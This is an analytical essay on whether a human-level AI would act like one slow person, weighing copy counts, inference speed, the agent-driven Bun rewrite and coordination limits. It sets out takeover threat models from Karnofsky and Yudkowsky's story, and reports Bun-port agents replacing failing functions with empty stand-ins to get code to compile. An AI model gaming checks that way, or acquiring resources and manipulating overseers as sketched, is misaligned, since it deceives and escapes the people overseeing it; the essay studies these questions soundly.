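# Would an AGI be just another slow human? How quickly a human-level AI could gain real-world leverage

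## What the claim says and why people find it plausible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person, though other definitions set different standards. Butterick complains in *Domination* that AGI has no single empirical definition, whereas everyone knows what landing astronauts on Mars would mean. He quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asks for resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Whether AGI exists yet depends on the definition. The economics writer Noah Smith argued on his blog Noahpinion in 2026 that it does, but plenty of researchers disagree.

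A common intuition is that an AI as able as a person would matter about as much as one more person, because it would have to earn money, win people over, wait for deliveries and deal with the law like anyone else. The slow-human model is the claim that an AGI could affect the world no faster than one capable person with ordinary means. The name is shorthand for several related views, and few writers hold all of them. People disagree about how quickly an AGI could gain leverage, meaning the power to cause large effects through money, computers, machines, people or institutions. A finance minister has much more leverage than a gifted student, even if the student scores higher on tests.

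A trained AI model is a large file of numbers. Developers produce the file by training, and the computation this takes is called training compute. The computation needed to run the model is called inference compute. Each running process is a copy, or instance, and many copies can run at once from the same file if there are enough computers. A model that only answers questions affects the world through whoever reads the answers. An agent is a model that takes actions over many steps using tools, for example by running code or using websites. An AGI working as an agent could, for example, write and sell software without a person carrying out each step.

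### What "human-level" leaves open

"Human-level" describes how well a system performs on tasks. It does not specify how many copies run, how fast each one works or what resources they have. In the online discussion *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, one participant imagines an AGI that takes over its servers and runs many fast copies of itself. Another objects that this assumes much more than "human-level" implies, since computing technology might stall for decades at a point where AI has human intelligence "but fifty times slower".

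Some arithmetic shows how far apart these pictures are. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. One copy that ran day and night at a fiftieth of human speed would get through about 175 hours' worth of work in a year, a little over four working weeks. A thousand copies running day and night at human speed would get through nearly 4,400 working years' worth. The quality of each hour's work is the same in both cases. (The larger figure assumes that the work divides neatly among the copies, which a lot of work does not.)

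Katja Grace says in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that arguments about AI danger tend to skip the empirical question of how much new cognitive labour there will be in total. "X-risk" means existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. She writes that AI systems probably could not take over the world if all of them together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, but probably could if together they were as capable as a million present-day civilisations.

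### Six assumptions and two versions

The slow-human model rests on six assumptions, which its supporters seldom list:

1. The AGI is one mind. Only one copy runs, or several copies add up to little more than one.
2. It works at human pace.
3. It has one person's access to money, computers, buildings and other people.
4. Its ability stays fixed. Neither its own research nor its developers' work makes it much more capable.
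5. It can affect the world only through slow physical and institutional channels, such as laboratories, factories, courts and procurement offices.
6. People notice what it is doing and stop it in time.

An AGI that is one mind of fixed ability, working at human pace with one person's access, will have roughly one person's effect almost by definition. But if either of the other two assumptions, slow channels and human response, held strictly enough, even a million fast copies would have only small effects. Showing that AI models are easy to copy therefore does not by itself refute the slow-human view, and a defender does not need to establish all six assumptions.

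The claim also has a weak and a strong version, and people switch between them. The weak version is that one human-level mind with ordinary means is no great danger. A participant in *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* comes close to this, calling an AGI that is as smart as a human in all aspects "not very dangerous", but one able to control the world's technology "pretty dangerous". The strong version is that no human-level AI could have rapid, large effects, no matter how many copies run or what they can access.

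The weak version fits the lives of billions of ordinary people, but it has critics too. Another participant in the same discussion argues that an AGI with the abilities of an ambitious, charismatic and methodical human, but radically nonhuman motives, could plausibly kill everyone without copying or improving itself. In the exchange that follows, the two sides disagree about what to conclude from history. Such people have tried to destroy particular groups, and very few have succeeded. One side finds the failures reassuring, while the other thinks the few successes matter more. Judging by that record, the weak version describes the usual case well but does not rule out the worst case.

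### What one person can do in a year

Any claim that an AGI would be faster than a person needs a baseline. The baseline here is a skilled professional, such as a programmer or an analyst, with a laptop, an internet connection and a bank account. This person works about 2,000 hours a year and attends to one thing at a time.

Swedish earnings give a rough idea of the money involved. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, reproduces a table that Dal Bó and colleagues compiled from Swedish records for men. Economists earn 530,000 kronor a year, doctors 640,000, and chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 1,926,000. At around ten kronor to the euro, these earnings range from about €53,000 to €193,000. After living costs, a professional could pay an assistant for part of the year or rent a modest amount of computing.

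No dataset measures what such a person gets done, so the rest is judgement. In a good year they might build one solid piece of software, start a small online business that covers its costs, finish a research paper or two, or win a few thousand regular readers. They can also sign contracts, open accounts and turn up in person, all of which an AI may find hard. Occasionally a lone programmer's tool spreads to millions of machines, but most people who gain great leverage take years to do it and use other people's labour and money. Higher intelligence does not raise this baseline much. Grace cites estimates that a person with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ.

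The baseline also shifts as tools improve. Grace points out that an AI agent making art would be much faster than a human artist of 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who already had image generators. A professional without AI tools is a steadier baseline for measuring an AGI's speed. Grace's comparison with humans who have AI tools is better for judging a contest, because the AGI's rivals would have AI as well. Barak and Edelman likewise would match an AI that plans for the long term against humans who have AI engineers and advisers.

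### Why ability alone seldom brings power

The claim seems plausible partly because the cleverest people are often not the ones running things, as they ought to be if intelligence were a quick route to leverage. Sweden offers a good test because its army examined nearly all young men for decades, and researchers could later compare their scores with their careers. In Barak and Edelman's table, the heads of large companies score about 0.85 standard deviations above the average and doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earn three times as much. Business Insider's *An uncomfortable view on what really makes a CEO successful*, which reported on a study of these conscripts, put the median chief executive of a large company in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability. In the study itself, *Are Ceos Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) combined cognitive ability, noncognitive ability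 and height, which put the same median executive in the top 5 per cent. They concluded that such traits appear "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top.

A stronger result, that ability stops rising with earnings near the top, is in dispute. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men, according to the abstract that Marginal Revolution (2023) reprinted. They found that average ability rose with wages overall, levelled off above €60,000 a year, and was slightly lower in the top 1 per cent than just beneath it. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* reports the opposite, that the link between ability and earnings grows steeper near the top. The case for the slow-human model is safer if it relies on the finding of Adams and colleagues, which does not depend on a plateau.

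François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, makes the argument about scientists. In an essay quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he sees no evidence that a person with an IQ of 170 is likelier to have more impact in their field than one with an IQ of 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used Einstein in a similar way. Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character* reproduces his remark to the Financial Times that if the smartest people wanted to dominate others, Einstein would have been rich and powerful. Einstein is a weak example here because LeCun's point concerns the desire to dominate, and we can learn little from a man who did not seek power about how much he could have gained by trying.

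One objection is that humans are too alike for the comparison to mean much, and that a mind well outside the human range might do far better. Grace doubts this. In chess, the gap between the worst and best human players is large compared with the gap between random play and an amateur's, and machines took from the 1950s to 1997 to go from amateur to champion. In any case, the slow-human model is about a mind at human level, not one well above it.

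Barak and Edelman add a reason why leaders in particular might gain little from extra intelligence. Predicting further ahead takes more skill and data, but many real systems are chaotic, so past some horizon even a very sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. A company strategy plays out over years and depends on the choices of thousands of people, so it soon passes that horizon. They expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

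### Culture, cooperation and the single scale

Grace explains the pattern mainly by arguing that human success comes from what people build up together rather than from individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order furniture, electronics and drinks from across the oceans. He can do this because earlier people shared and saved their discoveries, and because banks, messaging systems and markets let strangers coordinate. Chollet holds a similar view, which Crivello summarises in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* as the claim that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in civilisation, and that the environment is the present bottleneck.

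If that is right, an entity somewhat smarter than a person would get a somewhat larger share of existing technology, rather than somewhat better technology than everyone else has. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. Grace says that someone who expects one slightly superhuman AI to produce even better weapons is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

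She then asks what society would allow an AI to do. A person's power depends heavily on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them and grant them rights, and an AI may get none of this. Its owners would probably keep the money it earned, so it could work for years without gaining any resources of its own. In this respect, an AGI might start with less than the baseline professional has.

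In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017) objects to the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which AI will soon pass humans. He argues that minds are bundles of many abilities that vary separately. A squirrel, for example, can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but it is unintelligent in most other ways. Because engineering forces trade-offs, Kelly expects many specialised kinds of machine thinking, none of them general and none better than people at everything. He also coined the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He points out that experiments on living cells take months or years, however clever the experimenter. Kelly acknowledges that he could be wrong and that the chance of an AI singularity, a runaway rise in machine intelligence, is "greater than zero".

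*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, replies with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes many separate skills, and every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than the post's author because each of them beats him at every one. "Smarter" can therefore have a meaning without a single scale, though on this account machines would overtake people gradually, skill by skill. Kelly's objection also has less force against AGI as defined here, because a system can do most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person even if no single number measures its intelligence. His point about experiments still stands, and it concerns the assumption about slow channels.

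Recent experience gives the model some further support. In Smith's account, AI had by 2026 disproved a famous 87-year-old mathematical conjecture, while most people still commuted, sat at computers and collected paychecks much as before. He cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who blames governance and other frictions, and the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think humans already perform close to the limit in many tasks. But Smith is describing how fast firms and households have put AI to use, and an agent with its own aims would not always have to wait for them.

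### What the comparison with able people misses

None of the people in these examples could copy themselves. Von Neumann needed sleep, and his skill was lost when he died. A developer who has trained one AGI can start another equally able copy from the same file wherever there is inference compute to run it. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, bases his estimate of how many copies could run at once on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running one copy. Smith thinks replicability is the most obvious advantage machines have. The supply of human minds depends on the birth rate, whereas anyone with money can build more data centres.

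Grace's own argument is compatible with this. She writes that the fruits of greater intelligence will probably not look like society-level accomplishments "unless it is a society-scale entity", and she does not rule out great progress by a set of AI systems that together outmatch a large number of people. Her best guess is that AI systems would be better than humans both at absorbing humanity's stock of information and at coordinating with each other. If so, AGIs might have plenty of the culture and cooperation that she offers as the real source of human power. The Manhattan Project example is then a weaker objection to a hundred thousand copies than to one mind. It still has some force, because much of that workforce built and operated plants, and copies of a model could not do that physical work themselves.

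In posts that Smith quotes, Chollet wrote that machines will have faster processing and perfect memory, but that humans can mostly get the same benefits from external tools. Smith replies that people working together can share what they know only through conversation and explanation, while an AI can work directly with patterns too large and diffuse for anyone to explain.

The history of clever people therefore supports the weak version of the claim much more than the strong one. It covers only single minds working at human speed, so we can't infer from it what many copies of an AI, or faster ones, would do. Those copies would still need computers to run on and some way to act, and their speed would have to be measured.

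## How fast an AI thinks and works

Most of today's strongest AI systems are language models, which write one token at a time. A token is a short string of characters that averages about three-quarters of an English word. To produce one, the computer runs the text so far through the model and gets a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the computer has to produce them in order. Serial speed is how fast one copy of a model completes steps that must happen in order.

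### What sets the speed of one copy

For each new token, the chips fetch the model's parameters (the numbers in its file) from memory and do arithmetic with them. The fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic, so designers try to use fewer parameters for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. If each parameter takes up one byte, producing its reported 78.1 tokens a second for a single user would still mean moving about 3.8 trillion bytes every second. The model also has an optional module for speculative decoding, in which a helper that needs little computation guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks the guesses in one pass.

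The same model can run at very different speeds, depending partly on how much the user pays. A provider can serve many users each time it fetches the parameters, which makes each token cheaper but each user's copy slower. The developers of vLLM, open-source software for running models, report that one deployment of an older DeepSeek model reached 230 tokens a second per user, more than four times what most providers managed, though they are describing their own product. To increase speed, some providers use specialised chips and others round the parameters to fewer digits, which LLM Stats' *LLM Leaderboard* warns can lower quality. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

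Running more copies of an AI is another way to speed up work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faster sequential computation, which it calls depth, from more parallel computation, which it calls breadth. Ten copies that each write 60 tokens a second produce 600 tokens a second in total. They can check ten documents in the time one copy needs to check one, but they can't finish a proof in a tenth of the time if every step depends on the one before.

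A model reads much faster than it writes, because all the words of a prompt are available at the start and the chips can process them in parallel. In another vLLM deployment, a model began its reply less than a second after receiving a prompt of 10,000 tokens. That is about 7,500 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

### Output speeds in 2026

The table below converts AI output speeds to words and compares them with a person who reads 240 words a minute, speaks 150 and types 50. The AI speeds come from the *LLM Leaderboard* by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. Its *LLM Performance Leaderboard* defines output speed as the tokens a user receives per second while the model is generating. The speaking rate is a rule of thumb from LLM Stats, and the reading and typing rates are rough figures for an adult.

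| Model and effort setting | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of reading | Multiple of speaking | Multiple of typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 67 | 3,000 | 13 | 20 | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 89 | 4,000 | 17 | 27 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | 4,200 | 18 | 28 | 85 |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,178 | 53,000 | 220 | 350 | 1,060 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 71,000 | 300 | 470 | 1,420 |

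The models in the top three rows are among the most capable on the leaderboard. Mercury 2.5 and Celeris-1 have no intelligence score. The fastest model with a score, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, writes 428 tokens a second but scores 14, compared with 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon. So the fastest models don't yet do the best work.

An AI that writes 20 times as fast as a person speaks doesn't necessarily think 20 times as fast. People do a lot of thinking without putting it into words, and the strongest models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. At their highest effort settings in these tests, Claude Opus 5.5 took more than ten minutes to begin its answer, and GPT-6 Astra took nearly six.

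Time per task is a better guide. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, the model took 3.1 minutes per test task at its lowest effort setting and 19.2 at its highest, and its score rose from 43 to 57. In a later edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, the top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, took 41.5 minutes per task. Developers are using much of the models' speed to improve answers rather than to deliver them sooner.

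### Failures and checking

Those timings compare models with one another. A fair comparison with people would give both the same task, and would count the agent's failures and the time someone spends checking its work. Suppose an attempt takes the agent t minutes, checking takes a person c minutes, and a fraction q of attempts succeed. If the checker catches every failure and the agent simply tries again with the same chance of success, a correct result takes on average

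(t + c) / q minutes.

Imagine a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The agent needs 20 minutes, the check takes 30, and half the attempts succeed. A correct result then takes 100 minutes on average. The agent is six times as fast as the person on each attempt, but whoever relies on it saves only 20 minutes. Automatic checks can change this a great deal, since a test that runs in seconds costs almost no human time. (Time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, say nothing about how fast it works.)

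### The port of Bun

A software project from May 2026 shows what agents can do when the checking is mostly automatic. Bun is a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, with 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes how agents translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust under his supervision. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the port took 11 days. Sumner has a stake in the account because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation. In July, he found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which suggests that the company was shipping the new version to its users.

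Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. After that he ran about 50 workflows. In a typical one, one copy of the model wrote code, two more looked for errors in it, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies were producing 1,300 lines of code a minute, though none of the code worked yet. When the agents tried to build the program, they got about 16,000 compiler errors, which are places where the software that turns source code into a runnable program rejects the code. According to the newsletter article *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the code took about two days, fixing the compiler errors took 12 hours, and getting the tests to pass took about five days.

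Two minutes into the main run, the copies began interfering with each other's unsaved work. Later, when Sumner wanted the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The machine also ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the instructions when he saw a problem, rather than fixing the code by hand.

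He merged the port on 14 May, once all the tests passed on every platform (more than 60,000 of them on one version of Linux). The port is known to have broken 19 things that had worked before, all of which the team has since fixed. Claude Code began using the port on 17 June. On 8 July, Bun's other users could still get it only as a preview.

Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. That is his estimate, since nobody did the job by hand, but it allows a rough calculation of how much came from parallel work:

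- The agents wrote 690 million tokens in 11 days, an average of 726 a second.
- Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 62.2 tokens a second for a slightly later version of the model. At that speed, about 12 copies were writing at any moment, and one copy alone would have needed about 128 days.
- Three engineer-years in 11 days is about 100 times the pace of one engineer. Dividing by 12 leaves a factor of about eight and a half for a single copy.
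- A copy can run for 8,760 hours a year, against an engineer's 2,000 or so. This accounts for a factor of more than four, so for each hour worked, a copy was only about twice as fast as an engineer.

The copies also spent time waiting for compilers, tests and a slow disk, so a single copy would probably have needed longer than 128 days. Parallel work would then have sped up the port by a factor of more than 12, and at most about 64. At that upper limit, one copy would have been slower per hour than an engineer. Either way, the port is much better evidence against assuming that an AGI is one mind than against assuming that it works at human pace.

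The project was also a favourable case. Gergely says such a project needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will go. Sumner's bill would have been about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Most work has no ready-made set of tests to show when it is finished.

### Why one slow step matters so much

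The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in the 1960s that speeding up part of a job helps only as much as the rest of the job allows. If p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

The term 1 − p is the time for the part that stays the same, and p/s is the new time for the part that got faster.

A 100-day project might consist of 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for deliveries, experiments or other people. If thinking becomes 50 times as fast, the 80 days shrink to 1.6 and the project takes 21.6 days, which is less than a fivefold speed-up. Even infinitely fast thinking could not bring it below 20 days. If 99 of the 100 days are thinking, making thinking 50 times as fast cuts the project to about three days, a speed-up of more than 33 times.

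The Bun port shows the effect on a small scale. Writing the code took about two of the 11 days. If the copies had written it instantly and everything else had stayed the same, the port would still have taken about nine days, making it only about 1.2 times as fast.

The slow part can shrink, however. Bun's Linux tests ran in 60 parts at once, so that stage was already much shorter than it would have been on one machine. A fast thinker might also plan more carefully and need fewer experiments, or choose projects that involve little waiting. We can't use Amdahl's law to work out how much these methods could reduce the waiting, so anyone who predicts a large or small speed-up from fast thinking has to justify an assumption about that.

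### "That Alien Message"

The classic argument from speed is *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. It imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second. The flickers form a message of about four million bits, which takes a month and a half to arrive. A second message comes ten years later, and more follow.

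The scientists gradually work out that the messages are frames of a film from a universe with different physics, and that their own universe is probably a simulation running on a computer there. The beings who built it are rather dim and extremely slow. Without ever making them suspicious, humanity learns their psychology, persuades them to give it access to their internet, reads their physics papers, and gets one of them to mix some vials that produce tiny machines under human control. This takes three of the aliens' days from the start of two-way contact, which is half a billion years for the humans.

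Readers are meant to see themselves as the aliens and the AI as humanity. The story is relevant to the slow-human debate because its people are bright but individually no more than human. They win because years pass for them while their opponents are still in the middle of a sentence. A human-level AI could in principle have the same advantage if it ran fast enough.

The moral Yudkowsky himself draws is about how much a mind can learn from little data. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame. Such learning has a limit, because one bit of evidence can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but he thinks human science is nowhere near it. Critics reply that far too many explanations fit a few frames of film, and that sorting through them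 would take an impossible amount of computing. This part of the argument matters less for an AGI, since a human-level mind has no special gift for learning from little data, but the argument from speed still applies.

That argument assumes an unrealistic speed. Half a billion years in three days is about 60 billion times human speed, while the strongest models in the table above write 60 to 85 times as fast as a person types, and the Bun figures suggest that a copy does programming work at roughly an engineer's hourly pace. At 50 times human speed, an AI could do 150 days of thinking in three days. A capable person with 150 days to everyone else's three could plan a lot, but could not found new sciences.

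### Less computing power, and experiments to wait for

A common objection is that the people in the story have advantages an AI would lack. They have a whole civilisation to think with and their own universe in which to build computers and run physical experiments, while an AI would have only the machines its owners gave it. Humanity's combined thinking power would exceed the AI's until the AI had taken over a good part of the world, and that first partial takeover is much of what the story was supposed to explain. Kelly's point about slow experiments would also apply to the AI.

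The point about computing power is strong against one AGI on one cluster, but its strength against many copies depends on how much hardware they can get. The point about experiments has a partial answer in the story, where humanity learns much of what it needs from papers the aliens have already published. An AI could likewise read the existing scientific literature very quickly, and Genewein and colleagues note that today's models can take in several books in seconds. It would still have to wait for results nobody had yet obtained, just as humanity, in the final stage of the story, has to wait for an alien to mix the vials at alien speed.

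### How fast a brain-sized model could run

Jacob Cannell, who runs a market for rented computing power, argues that hardware limits how much faster than a brain an AI could think. The brain's basic steps are about a million times slower than a computer's, but he thinks this is probably an efficient choice given the energy the brain has. Running slowly lets the brain make full use of a very large memory at every step, whereas a chip must keep moving data back and forth. He concludes that a brain-sized model on ordinary chips would run nowhere near a million times faster than a brain, and that even a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware.

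The human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. A model with one parameter per synapse, all in use at every step, would need to read about 2,000 times as much data from memory for each token as DeepSeek V4 Pro does. To keep the same output speed, its operators would have to spread it over many more chips, which would lose time passing results to each other.

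Cannell's critics reply that an AI need not be as compact or energy-efficient as a brain. If energy is not scarce, someone can build a factory-sized machine and power it accordingly. This is a good answer to the claim that machines can't surpass people, but Cannell doesn't claim that. It is a weaker answer about serial speed, because a bigger machine can more easily run more steps in parallel than run successive steps faster.

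His argument also depends on how large an AGI would have to be. Existing models already do skilled programming while using, at each step, only a small fraction as many connections as the brain has. If an AGI is a modest extension of these models, it could probably write at least as fast as they do. If it has to be as large as the brain, it might run at close to human speed or slower until the hardware improves. In either case, it would be far slower than the AI in Yudkowsky's story.

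## How many copies could run, and whether they would work together

The speed of one copy has a fairly low limit, but the number of copies can grow as long as someone supplies the hardware. A developer who has just trained a model already controls a lot of it, because training takes vastly more computation than running one copy.

Engineers count computation in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. To produce a token, a computer does about two FLOP for every parameter the model uses. In training it does about six, because it must also work out how to adjust each parameter, and it repeats this for many trillions of tokens. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second produces only about 1.6 billion tokens in a year. Once training ends, the same machines can therefore run a great many copies side by side:

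copy-years = training compute / (compute per second of one copy × seconds in a year).

One copy-year is one copy running for a year, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds.

### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Karnofsky put numbers into this calculation in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. In a footnote, he assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million copies for a year, which he rounds to 300 million. He points out that this is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

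Karnofsky based both inputs on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but chose values that fit an early arrival, around 2036. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. With her central figure and the same training run, the number of copies would drop to about 32 million. Karnofsky says that using her central assumptions throughout would give a higher number than his, though for a later date. He also describes the exercise as a way of setting bounds, not a literal forecast.

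Karnofsky uses the number to argue that AIs with roughly human abilities would be dangerous enough, because they could come to outnumber people and command more resources. Other writers had described a superintelligence that outwits everyone. Karnofsky's AIs could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they already had, which might push their number into the billions. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet.

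Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs coordinate against humanity. He relies on the same assumption to answer the objection that rival companies and governments would each have AIs, so none could dominate. A balance of power doesn't help, he says, if the AIs on every side cooperate. The formula gives the size of the AI population but doesn't show that the AIs would work together, and a large population that can't work together is much less of a threat.

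### The same sum with present numbers

Inputs closer to today's models give a smaller population. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on training, and the finished model needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and writes 50 tokens a second. One copy then needs 10¹³ FLOP per second, so the compute used for training could run about 1.6 million copies for a year. That is 1/200 of Karnofsky's figure, because the training run is 2,000 times smaller but each copy needs only a tenth as much compute.

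The illustration assumes the compute needed to run a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the illustration is near the low end. At 600 billion FLOP per token, the same training compute would run about 530,000 copy-years.

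Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and Epoch AI assumes that they do only 5 to 30 per cent of the arithmetic they are capable of when they run models. Training also leaves some capacity idle, so the estimate depends on the ratio between the two rates of use. If chips reach 40 per cent in training and 10 per cent in running, the total falls from 1.6 million copy-years to about 400,000. The number of copies that could run at once also depends on how long training took. If it took three months, the same machines could run about 1.6 million copies at once and would complete the 400,000 copy-years in three months.

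Long reasoning uses up many of the tokens. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 an hour, so each hour it would do between 11 minutes and 1.8 hours of human work. Running all year without a break, it would do the work of 0.8 to 8 people. The 400,000 copy-years come to between about 300,000 and three million human working years.

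Developers can also run several attempts at each task and keep the best one. With five attempts, the range drops to roughly 60,000 to 600,000 working years. The low end is still about six times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counts at the leading AI companies. These figures assume that the copies can do the work, which is true of today's models for only some tasks.

### What one company could run

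Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that OpenAI ran its models in 2025 on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That hardware would produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A second calculation, based on about four billion ChatGPT messages a day, gave 20 trillion. Their final estimate had a median of 19 trillion.

They then had to decide how many tokens equal a day of human work. If people think at about 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could run 80 million digital workers. If a day's work instead takes 800,000 to eight million tokens, as token counts on software tasks suggest, the number falls to between 2.4 and 24 million. Their combined estimate has a median of 7 million and a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. (The figure in the abstract is "tens of millions".)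 Dividing OpenAI's computation by an estimate of what a human brain does would have given only about 100,000.

Seven million workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, though they could do only the tasks that AI could already do in 2025. Running them would also have meant displacing paying customers, because the estimate counts all the hardware that was serving those customers. Emberson and Sevilla (2026), in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. An AGI's developer might therefore have enough hardware to run millions of copies and still assign most of them to other work, such as serving paying customers.

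However, the number of copies that a given set of chips can run should rise quickly. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Some of that fall comes from price competition. Genewein and colleagues use a more cautious rate of four times a year for the computation alone, which would still make a fixed workload about a million times cheaper after ten years. They add that more advanced AIs may need much more computation, which would cancel part of the gain. A thousand copies of a new model may therefore be expensive to run at first but become cheap within a few years.

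### Advantages of digital minds

A population of copies would differ from the same number of people. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power:

- AI can take in and put out information faster.
- It can process information faster.
- It can have a much larger working memory, and today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
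- It can move from one computer to another, perhaps even while running.
- Its operators can copy it without loss, and can back it up, pause it and resume it.
- Copies can share what they learn at high bandwidth.

A lossless copy of an AI has its memory as well as its abilities. Suppose one copy has spent a week learning how a company's software works. Its operators could save that state and start a thousand copies with the same knowledge, whereas a firm that hired a thousand people would have to train each one. Operators can also pause copies when demand falls and restart them later with nothing lost, so the workforce can shrink and grow within hours.

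Copies of the same model could also pool the parameter adjustments that each one derives from its own work, so that all of them improve from what any one has tried. But Genewein and colleagues note that a record of someone else's actions doesn't always contain enough to teach a learner how to act. Current models also have fixed parameters once training ends, so their copies mostly share notes, files and messages, as people do. Researchers are still trying to make models learn on the job.

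A group of AIs that could communicate fast enough might also need fewer layers of management. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that could talk to every employee. They think that millions or billions of human-level systems running much faster than people would be hard to distinguish from a superintelligence, which they define as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at almost everything.

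### What identical copies lack

Two heads are better than one partly because they make different mistakes. Copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge and tend to fall for the same tricks. Statistics offers a way to see how much this matters. Suppose n copies each estimate a quantity and someone averages the answers. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r, the group is worth

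n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimators. With no correlation, a thousand copies are worth a thousand. With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand copies are worth only 3.3, and a million copies are worth barely more. This is a limit on judgement and checking. It doesn't affect a thousand copies that process a thousand different documents.

Coordination takes time and effort. The software engineer Fred Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because n people have n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Ten workers make 45 pairs, and a thousand make nearly half a million. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which adding agents brought smaller and smaller gains, or made results worse. Their explanations include duplicated output, too little diversity and growing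 coordination overhead.

Human organisations also gain from specialisation. A hospital gets more from a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a pharmacist than from three people who know a little of everything. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, because the members are the same generalist model with different instructions. Such groups mostly gain from working in parallel. They consider it an open research question whether copies can do more together than separately. Developers could in principle train many real specialists and copy each one as needed, but that costs more than writing new instructions.

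### When groups of agents beat a single agent

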